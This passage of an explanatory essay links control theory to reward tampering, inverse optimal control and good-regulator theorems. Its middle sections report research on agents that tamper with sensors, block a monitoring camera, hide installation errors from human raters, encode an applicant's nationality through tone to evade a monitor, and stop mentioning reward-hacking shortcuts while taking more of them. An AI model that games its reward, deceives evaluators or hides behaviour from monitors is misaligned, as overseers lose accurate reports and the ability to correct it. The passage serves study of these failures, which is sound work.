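The next example replaces the candle with a small lamp that the policy controls. The lamp warms the thermometer by h degrees without warming the room, and using it adds a penalty of 0.01h². The designer wants a low average of x² + u², but computes the penalty from the thermometer reading, y = x + h, so the total penalty is y² + u² + 0.01h².

| | Heater power | Lamp's effect on the reading | True deviation | Penalty from the reading | Designer's cost |
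|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without the lamp | 0.99 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best policy with the lamp | 0.50 | +5.0 | −5.0 | 0.50 | 25.5 |

Using the lamp halves the policy's penalty but makes the designer's loss about 26 times as high. If the penalty for using the lamp were a hundredth as large, the best policy would leave the heater almost off and the room 9.9 degrees too cold.

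A thermostat with a fixed control law for the heater would never use the lamp, because its formula doesn't search for ways to correct the reading with less effort. But its designer may have built in a similar error. Suppose the thermostat hangs above the radiator, and each unit of heating warms the thermometer directly by 5 degrees. Holding the reading at the setpoint leaves the room 3.3 degrees too cold. A tuning program that searched over thermostat positions during the design, comparing them by y² + u², would favour this one, since the reading reaches the setpoint with a third less heating.

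A sensor that the actions cannot affect gives some protection. If half the weight on the reading goes to a second thermometer that is too far away for the lamp to warm, the best policy leaves the room only 0.2 degrees too cold.

The lamp is worth using only because of how the designer computes the reward. There are three arrangements to keep apart:

- The agent cannot see the state, but its reward depends on the true state. This is the standard POMDP. The lamp is then useless, because it does not warm the room and a filter can subtract its known effect from the reading. The designer needs access to the true state to compute such a reward, for example in a simulator.
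- The reward depends on observations, as in the lamp example.
- The agent cannot always see its reward. The reward still counts, but the agent learns its value only sometimes, such as when a supervisor is present.

### Rewarding the believed state

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna analyse rewards computed from observations. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as editing the program that computes it, from tampering with the function's inputs. To find the agent's incentives, they diagram which quantities influence which others. An agent has a reason to control a quantity if a path leads from its action through that quantity to its reward. The lamp is on such a path when the reward depends on the reading.

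One of their proposals against input tampering is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the raw observation. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at its setpoint or 5 degrees too cold, and the thermometer is exact. The agent can leave the thermometer alone or cover it with a warm pack that makes it always show the setpoint. The penalty is the squared deviation from the setpoint.

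| Penalty computed from | Expected penalty, uncovered | Expected penalty, covered |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | 12.5 | 0 |
| The belief, with a model that includes the pack | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The belief, with a model that omits the pack | 12.5 | 0 |
| The square of the average believed deviation | 12.5 | 6.25 |

An agent with a correct model gains nothing by using the pack. A covered thermometer provides no information, so the agent's belief stays at one half and the expected penalty at 12.5. More generally, the beliefs the agent might hold after a reading average out to its prediction before the reading, so an action that affects only the sensor can't change the expected penalty. Kosoy (2019) similarly points out in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, leaves every policy's expected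 return unchanged.

The protection disappears if the model omits the pack. The agent then treats the reading as accurate, and the reward is as easy to manipulate as before. A model learned from readings could easily have this fault, since its training data may not include a covered thermometer. The readings may also be insufficient to distinguish warming the room from warming only the thermometer, unless the two affect later readings differently, for example in how quickly they fall.

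The last row of the table shows a subtler mistake. The designer squares the average deviation instead of averaging the penalty over the belief. Uncertainty then lowers the penalty, so the agent gains by making itself less certain.

### Rewards the agent cannot always see

An agent may have to learn about a reward that it rarely or never observes. Kosoy shows that this can be impossible even when no action does permanent damage. The simplest example has two possible worlds. One action is always right in the first world and another is always right in the second, but the agent's observations are the same in both.

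The room with the candle can have this problem too. Suppose the reward is minus the squared true deviation, and the agent knows neither the heat loss nor whether there is a candle. Holding the setpoint takes a heater power of 1 if the loss is 1 and there is a candle, but 0.5 if the loss is 0.5 and there is no candle. Every policy produces the same readings in both cases, so the agent can't learn which power is right from this thermometer, however much experience it has.

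Kosoy therefore restricts attention to rewards that depend only on differences the agent could detect. In this approach, a state specifies the probability of every future observation under every course of action. The reward must vary continuously with these probabilities, and the reward of a random mixture of two states must be the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment that is certain to end eventually and gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

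The experiment can damage the agent's work. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery ruin the metal's shape, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see every ball's position and colour, but must weigh one to find out its reward.

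Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. The bound applies when the agent observes the state as a label but may not know what the label means for its reward. It requires experiments of limited expected length and an environment without traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. The approach has trouble with outcomes after the agent's destruction. A bodyguard robot destroyed while blocking a bullet can't run any more experiments, so a reward of this kind can't depend on whether the person survives.

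In 2024, Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes, which explicitly model how the reward is revealed to the agent. The agent interacts with both an environment and a monitor, which has its own states. At each step, the agent receives either the environment's reward or a symbol meaning "not observed". Its task is to maximise all the rewards, including the hidden ones. An agent that treated hidden penalties as zero would instead learn to misbehave whenever its supervisor was absent.

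Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can learn an optimal policy if it can observe the reward for every environment state and action under some condition of the monitor, and can keep doing so as it explores. If even one reward is never observable, the agent has no guarantee of learning an optimal policy. It can then aim for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had its lowest possible value. In their example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to something the agent can never see. The cautious agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a more valuable treasure.

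While learning, a cautious agent might give up on rewards that are merely hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues address this with an algorithm that sometimes switches to a second procedure, used only to observe rewards the agent has not yet seen. They prove that the experience it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and it learned faster than earlier algorithms on more than four dozen benchmarks.

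These results assume a truthful monitor, which may hide a reward but never reports a false one. They therefore don't cover the candle, the lamp or the warm pack.

### People who see only part of the result

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of results, the developers fit a reward to those choices, and the model learns to maximise it. These people act as the sensor, because the reward depends on what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the policy sees the full state but the person sees only part of it.

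G is the true return of a run, and G_obs is the return the person expects after seeing the observable part. The person usually prefers the run with the higher G_obs, but mistakes are more likely when the two values are close. If each state always produces the same observation, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The best policy under this training therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, whereas the designer wants to maximise J, the average of G.

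Two errors account for the difference. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for their averages under a policy, so that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its E⁺ and its J_obs are higher. It shows *overjustification* if both its E⁻ and its J are lower, which means it gives up real value to make a better impression.

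Lang and colleagues prove that when training favours the wrong policy, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur. A policy that is best for J_obs but not for J has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is best for J but not for J_obs. By the equation, it must also have a higher E⁺ − E⁻. So either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

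In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it. A successful installation looks the same with or without hiding. A silent log means that the assistant either skipped the package or hid a failure. Suppose half of all installations succeed, and that success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0. Suppose also that the person thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and so values it at −1.

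| Action | True average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install, hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −1 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, but if the person's suspicion rises above 50%, it favours revealing errors instead. In experiments with a simulated person, Lang and colleagues found such a threshold exactly where their theory predicted. Suspicion can also do harm. In a second example, a silent log usually means success, and a person who doubts this pushes the assistant to produce long, detailed logs that the person would rather not read.

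The theorem assumes the person does not know the policy. If the person knew it exactly, knew the environment's probabilities and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, for much the same reason that the warm pack is useless when the model is correct.

A developer could try to correct for what the person believes. In four small tests where ordinary training went wrong, this correction found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because the feedback does not always determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log with or without hiding, so the person's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, and the learned reward may greatly overvalue the one with hiding.

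Experiments with real people gave similar results. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a language model better at convincing evaluators with limited time that its answers were correct, but no better at its tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. As a remedy, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 showing evaluators a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. This gives evaluators more information, but it also makes the reward depend on outcomes, which can bring back another kind of tampering.

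### Blocking the camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study tampering that takes several steps. In their simplest test, an agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in undetected, and then push in the first.

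The agent receives 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per step. The ideal reward, which the agent does not see, gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary PPO training, and to push in a single box under training with the proposed remedy. Without the step penalty, the reward rules give these returns.

| Training | Learned behaviour | Return the agent receives | Ideal return |
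|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Block the camera, push in both boxes | 2 | 0 |
| MONA | Push in one box | 1 | 1 |

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) uses a short horizon to protect against behaviour such as blocking the camera. Training judges each action only by its immediate reward, equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so blocking the camera earns nothing from the boxes that follow. An overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later, which keeps the agent from being aimless. Westenbroek and colleagues' Lyapunov term served a similar purpose for short-sighted controllers.

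In the grid, the approval came from a policy that was already optimal for the ideal reward, which is more help than a real overseer could give. Some tests added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. Even with good approval, the agent blocked the camera more often when Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon. With very noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. MONA also removed camera-blocking from an agent that always did it at the start of training.

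The overseer's approval has to reflect whether a plan looks sensible in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened after another model completed the task, multi-step tampering returned. They therefore object to Liang and colleagues' proposal to show evaluators the outcome.

MONA also does nothing to prevent tampering within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. The agent still has a reason to make each action look good to the overseer. It will not learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, so Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for present systems.

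### Penalties that depend on detection

A common alternative is to penalise bad behaviour whenever a monitor detects it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates for AI agents. If breaking a rule gains a reward of g, and a monitor detects the violation with probability p and imposes a penalty of L, breaking the rule pays whenever

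g > pL

If a violation adds 1 to the agent's reward and detection subtracts 10, a violation that the monitor detects 20% of the time lowers the reward by 1 on average. If the agent learns a version that the monitor detects only 5% of the time, the violation raises the reward by 0.5 on average. More training can therefore make the agent less safe by improving its ability to avoid detection. Baum argues that better monitors help but do not remove this incentive.

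Farquhar and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind with a language model that reviewed loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

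Ordinary training exceeded that score, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively, and then to reject them because of that tone. With MONA, changing the stated nationality did not affect the decisions.

However, the monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

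Google has clearer evidence that training can hide behaviour. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to the reward) became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

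If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the words used in the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. However, the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

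## Can any feedback controller be described as a reward maximiser?

Every feedback controller maximises some reward if any reward is allowed, because the reward can be for doing exactly what the controller does. If only ordinary penalties on error and effort are allowed, some stable controllers do not minimise any of them. Even when a controller does minimise such a penalty, its actions may be consistent with several combinations of beliefs and goals.

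### From the law back to the reward

Take the heated room without noise, x′ = x + u, and the law u = −kx, which is stable for k between 0 and 2. Control engineers use the name inverse optimal control for the search for a reward that makes a given law optimal. If the penalty has the form x² + Ru² with no discounting, the Riccati equation gives

R = (1 − k)/k²

A gain of 0.5 corresponds to an effort weight of 2, as in the earlier example, and a gain of 0.25 to a weight of 12. At k = 1 the weight is 0. Above 1 it becomes negative, so no ordinary effort penalty produces these gains, although the room is stable for any gain between 1 and 2. A controller with k = 1.5 uses more effort than one with k = 1 and overshoots the setpoint, while k = 1 removes the deviation entirely.

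A negative weight on u² means that using the heater earns reward. With k = 1.5, the penalty is x² − (2/9)u², and the control law has the lowest total penalty of any that brings the room to its setpoint. But a policy that makes the temperature swing ever more widely would collect unlimited reward.

The limit on k disappears if the penalty can include products of x and u. The penalty (u + kx)² is zero when the controller follows its law and positive otherwise, so it makes u = −kx optimal for every k, including k = 2.5, which makes the temperature diverge. Penalising deviations in the same way makes the behaviour of a broken thermostat, or any other rule, optimal. Describing a controller as a reward maximiser in this sense therefore excludes no behaviour, and nobody can write down the reward without already knowing the law.

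A designer's false belief about the heater can also explain the gain of 1.5. If the designer thinks the heater delivers only two thirds of what the controller commands, their model is x′ = x + (2/3)u. With no penalty on control effort, the best law for that model is u = −1.5x.

Rudolf Kalman solved the continuous-time problem in 1964 for linear plants with one actuator and a visible state. Apart from technical conditions, a stabilising linear law minimises some quadratic cost, with a non-negative penalty on the state and a positive one on effort, exactly when

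|1 + G(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

where G is the response of the loop. This is the inequality behind LQR's stability margins. Kalman's result adds that every stabilising law satisfying it is an LQR policy for some cost.

For example, a proportional-derivative controller u = −k₁x − k₂v pushes an object of unit mass that slides without friction. Working backwards, the penalty it minimises is

k₁²x² + (k₂² − 2k₁)v² + u²

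The weight on velocity is non-negative only if k₂² is at least 2k₁. With k₁ = 100, k₂ must be at least 14.1, and an object released from rest overshoots its target by at most 4%. A controller with k₂ = 10 is also stable and overshoots by 16%, but it does not minimise any ordinary quadratic penalty, because the weight on velocity would have to be −100.

The recovered penalty is not unique. Multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the optimal controller unchanged. Without discounting, so does adding W(x′) − W(x), the kind of term that Westenbroek and colleagues used to help learning.

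### Beliefs and goals can trade places

Later researchers extended the inverse problem to LQG controllers, which receive only noisy readings. For example, Xiangli Chen and Brian Ziebart published a method in 2015 for fitting a quadratic cost to observed behaviour in this setting. The extension adds a difficulty, because an observer may not know how much sensor noise the controller's model assumes.

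In the heated room, with a filter gain f and a control gain K, the filter and the control rule combine into

u(t) = (1 − f)(1 − K) u(t−1) − fK y(t)

Swapping f and K leaves this formula unchanged. The earlier room, with a thermometer variance of 6 and an effort weight of 2, therefore has the same optimal policy as a room with a thermometer variance of 2 and an effort weight of 6. Both rooms have a disturbance variance of 1.

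| | Distrusts the thermometer | Reluctant to use the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer variance | 6 | 2 |
| Effort weight | 2 | 6 |
| Filter gain f | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Control gain K | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Policy | 0.33 u(t−1) − 0.17 y(t) | 0.33 u(t−1) − 0.17 y(t) |
| Belief when the action is −1 | 2 degrees too warm, variance 2 | 3 degrees too warm, variance 1 |
| Average cost | 4 | 4 |

Both explanations imply the same actions for every sequence of readings, so no sequence of readings can distinguish them. Inspecting the controller's internals may not distinguish them either. If the controller stores only its last action, the stored number represents a belief of "2 degrees too warm" under one explanation and "3 degrees too warm" under the other.

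More assumptions can determine which explanation is correct. If the observer knows that the thermometer's variance is 6 and assumes that the controller's beliefs are correct, f must be 1/3. The observer could also tell the explanations apart if someone fitted a perfect thermometer and recomputed the policy for the same goal, because the new law would be u = −0.5y under the first explanation and u = −0.33y under the second.

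In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe planning as deriving a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning as deriving a goal from a policy and a model. Even when the model is known, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine the reward only if it is given optimal policies for several environments.

The formula also solves the inverse LQG problem for this room. Take a controller u(t) = αu(t−1) − βy(t), with α at least 0 and β between 0 and 1. Suitable gains f and K exist exactly when

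α ≤ (1 − √β)²

and they are then unique up to the exchange. The condition means that deviations die away without oscillating. A controller with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 is stable but oscillates, so it is not optimal for any ordinary choice of penalties and noise. The earlier policy, with α = β = 0.25, is exactly on the boundary, and there f and K are equal.

A change in goals can offset a change in beliefs outside linear control too. In the example of the room whose window may be open, the belief of 0.55 and the penalties of 10 and 15 gave expected penalties of 5.5 and 6.75. A belief of 0.5 with penalties of 11 and 13.5 gives the same expected penalties and therefore the same choice, because the choice depends only on the products of probability and penalty.

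### When does a machine solve a POMDP?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as a rational agent when doing so improves predictions of its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead ask whether a system's internal workings are consistent with beliefs and a goal.

They start from a machine whose internal state determines its output and changes, possibly at random, with each input. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map that assigns to each internal state a belief about the POMDP's hidden state. The machine solves the POMDP under this interpretation if it meets two conditions:

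- When an input arrives, the belief assigned to the new internal state is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief, the action and the input.
- In every internal state, the output is an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

The heated room's policy u(t) = 0.25u(t−1) − 0.25y(t) meets both conditions if its internal state is its current action and the map assigns to an action u a Gaussian belief with mean −2u and variance 1. Biehl and Virgo's formal definition covers only beliefs over finitely many states, but the check is the same. Their example is a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1, the probability of one of two hidden states in a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. From 0, the number moves to 0.25 after one input and to 0.67 after the other, as Bayes' rule requires.

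The hidden state and the reward are part of the interpretation, so the machine never has to observe a reward and the POMDP need not match the machine's real surroundings. Suppose an engineer uses u = −0.5y in the room with a thermometer variance of 2. This policy is not optimal there, but it is optimal in a POMDP where the thermometer is perfect. The machine's behaviour is consistent with the belief that the deviation equals the thermometer reading, even though that belief is wrong.

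The definition requires exact Bayesian beliefs, so a neural network that only approximates a filter does not satisfy it for the POMDP its designers had in mind. It places very few restrictions on goals. If the reward is always zero, every action is optimal, so any machine solves a POMDP with a single hidden state and zero reward. Finding some interpretation is therefore no evidence that the machine has a goal. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for the machine and its POMDP together.

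Penalising complexity is one way to rule out contrived rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who in 2018 calculated the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device". Their prior assigns higher probability to goals that shorter programs can specify. A reward such as −(u + kx)² contains the whole control law, so describing the system as maximising that reward should have no advantage over describing it as a device.

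### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. They concluded that designers must make a model, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

The theorem itself is much weaker. Suppose the weather is cold or mild and the heater can run high or low. In cold weather, the room reaches 20 degrees on high and 10 on low. In mild weather, it reaches 30 on high and 20 on low. The regulator measures the weather and sets the heater to minimise the entropy of the room's temperature, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The best rule is to run the heater high in cold weather and low in mild weather, so the temperature is always 20 and its entropy is zero.

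Conant and Ashby proved that randomising never helps a regulator lower the entropy of its results. If the regulator takes different actions in the same system state, and they lead to different results, it can lower the entropy by always taking the action whose result is more common overall. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a fixed function from the system's state to an action, and they counted that function as a model of the system.

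A constant function also counts as a model, as Richens and colleagues point out. A heater powerful enough to bring the room to 40 degrees in any weather could run at full power all the time. The entropy of the room's temperature would be zero, and the heater would qualify as both a good regulator and a model of the weather. Entropy also does not distinguish a room that is always at 40 degrees from one that is always at 20.

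Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Wentworth instead gives the regulator incomplete data and replaces entropy with expected utility as the objective. The simplest optimal regulator then takes the same action whenever two sets of data lead to the same belief about the state. It behaves as if it computed the belief and discarded the data, but it need not compute a belief internally.

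The full repair adds a memory. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary and later receives more information that determines which task it faces. Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to the Bayesian belief under these conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to store it until it decides.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without losing optimality.
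- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs, at least one task has a different best response.

The proportional-integral (PI) controller shows why the last condition matters. Its running sum cannot distinguish a heat loss from a drifting setpoint, because its one task never requires that distinction. If the controller could later be instructed to report whether the door was open, the best controller would have to store more than this sum.

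*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the behavioural result to entropy with incomplete data and random outcomes. The post stresses that the theorem describes inputs and outputs, not internal structure. A commenter objected that the theorem doesn't cover a room thermostat. The theorem's regulator never observes the outcome it regulates, and the set-up doesn't include time, whereas a thermostat repeatedly measures and corrects the temperature. The author replied that the theorem was a toy model for studying agents and was probably useless for most practical control.

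### A thermostat's beliefs

A newer theorem does cover thermostats. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider any deterministic machine that interacts with a deterministic environment in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the machine and the environment. The machine is a good regulator if the pair stays in the good set forever from at least one starting point.

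Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cools by 1 degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it as it is at 20. The good set contains all temperatures from 19 to 21. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it cycles through four combinations of heater state and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

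The theorem interprets each thermostat state in this cycle as a belief, meaning a set of possible temperatures without probabilities. In the "on" state, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 19 or 20, and in the "off" state, that it is 20 or 21. If the heater is on, the thermostat predicts 20 or 21 for the next step. A reading of 21 rules out 20 and switches the thermostat to "off", whose belief includes 21. A reading of 20 leaves it on, with a belief that no longer records the exact reading. The rules allow this loss of information as long as the new belief includes every temperature that the old belief and the reading left possible.

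Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind, in which its beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The converse also holds. They do not assume that the regulator is simple or sees the whole environment, but they do assume that everything is deterministic. Gaussian noise would eventually push the temperature out of any bounded good set.

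The model can be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator, but it has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that designers must start by building a model. The observer must also choose the machine's boundary, its goal and the situations in which it succeeds, and different choices can lead to different beliefs.

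Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, ask how the copy of the disturbance inside a classical controller relates to beliefs of this kind. They analyse a general version of the principle, with these assumptions:

- An environment affects the plant and the controller, but they do not affect it.
- From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
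- Once the system is on target, the controller's state evolves without using any measurements.
- On target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and the controller.

The first three imply that the controller, once on target, is a simplified copy of the whole system. With the fourth, it is a copy of the environment alone. Either copy gives the controller a belief, which is the set of states that correspond to its own state.

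When a controller cancels a daily temperature cycle exactly, its error is zero and its memory cycles every 24 hours like a clock. Each state of that memory is a belief about the time of day, and the belief stays correct because the memory cycles at the right speed. Baltieri and colleagues describe this as a very simple form of filtering that ignores its observations. They find the fourth assumption hard to justify, and the third fails when noise forces the controller to keep correcting errors.

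### What many goals reveal

None of these results proves that a regulator has learned how its surroundings work, because an observer supplies the interpretation. Richens and colleagues prove something closer to that for agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. They also assume that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

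Someone who can query this agent's policy can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, the goals might be for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so varying the threshold and finding where its choice changes gives an estimate of the action's probability of success. If that probability is 0.5 and the agent has only half the best possible chance of achieving its goals, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 101 steps and 0.01 for goals with 10,001 steps.

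Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to a simple thermostat. The bound is useless when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A setpoint dial adds goals, but not long sequences of them. The theorem also assumes full observation, and what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables remains open. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

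### Controllers without models

Richard Kennaway's *Without models* argues that many controllers succeed without a model. There and in the discussion below it, a model is something whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the world do, so that it can be used to predict them. Kennaway accepts that some controllers contain one, such as the Smith predictor, which simulates a plant with a delay. A thermostat and a car's cruise control do not, because their designer has a model but does not build it into the device.

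Vladimir Nesov, one of the critics, replied that the definition was too loose to exclude anything. A thermometer reading corresponds to the temperature, so a thermostat seems to have a model with one variable. Kennaway grants this but answers that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing. The rule for switching on and off explains the thermostat's behaviour, and that rule does not represent anything.

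Another commenter, SilasBarta, proposed that a controller has a model if it shares mutual information with its environment, meaning that knowing the controller makes the environment easier to describe. Kennaway objected that nobody normally uses the word "model" so broadly. The objection seems right, since a puddle carries information about recent rain and so would count as having a model of it.

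Another criticism was that a thermostat owes its success to its designer's model, much as a person may benefit from following a rule that someone else worked out. Kennaway replied that once the thermostat is running, only what the designer put into it matters, not how the designer arrived at it.

A working controller does carry information about its plant, as the critics say, but the amount can be very small. If the law u = −0.5x keeps a room stable, and the room follows x′ = x + bu, where x′ is the next value of x and b is unknown, an observer can conclude only that b is between 0 and 4. By contrast, an observer can work out an environment's transition probabilities almost exactly from the behaviour of a competent agent with many long-horizon goals.

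The PI controller is a harder case for Kennaway's definition. An engineer could build it as a proportional term plus a running sum, with no signal that stands for the heat loss, or as the equivalent version from the earlier section, which predicts the next temperature from an estimate of the loss. Both versions produce the same actions when they start from matching values, but only the second clearly contains a model in Kennaway's sense. Kennaway's claim is about mechanisms, so testing it requires looking inside the device. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues guarantees an interpretation for the thermostat whatever mechanism it contains, so it does not refute Kennaway.

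### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, drew a related distinction in a 2019 essay, *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can generate or evaluate many candidates and keep the best, as evolution and search algorithms do. A control process has only one run through the world, so it cannot go back and try another action. A thermostat is a control process that does not generate or evaluate candidates.

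Selection and control often occur together. A program that tunes a thermostat's gains in simulation selects a controller. Reinforcement learning similarly selects a policy, which then controls the plant. Model predictive control selects a new plan at every step.

The phrase "reward maximiser" can therefore refer to a controller that was selected because it earned high reward, or to one that compares actions by their reward. The two can behave identically until a new option appears. Suppose someone installs the lamp from the earlier example, which warms only the thermometer. A model predictive controller whose penalty depends on the thermometer reading will start using the lamp as soon as its model and its list of actions include it, while a thermostat tuned to minimise the same penalty will keep using its old formula.
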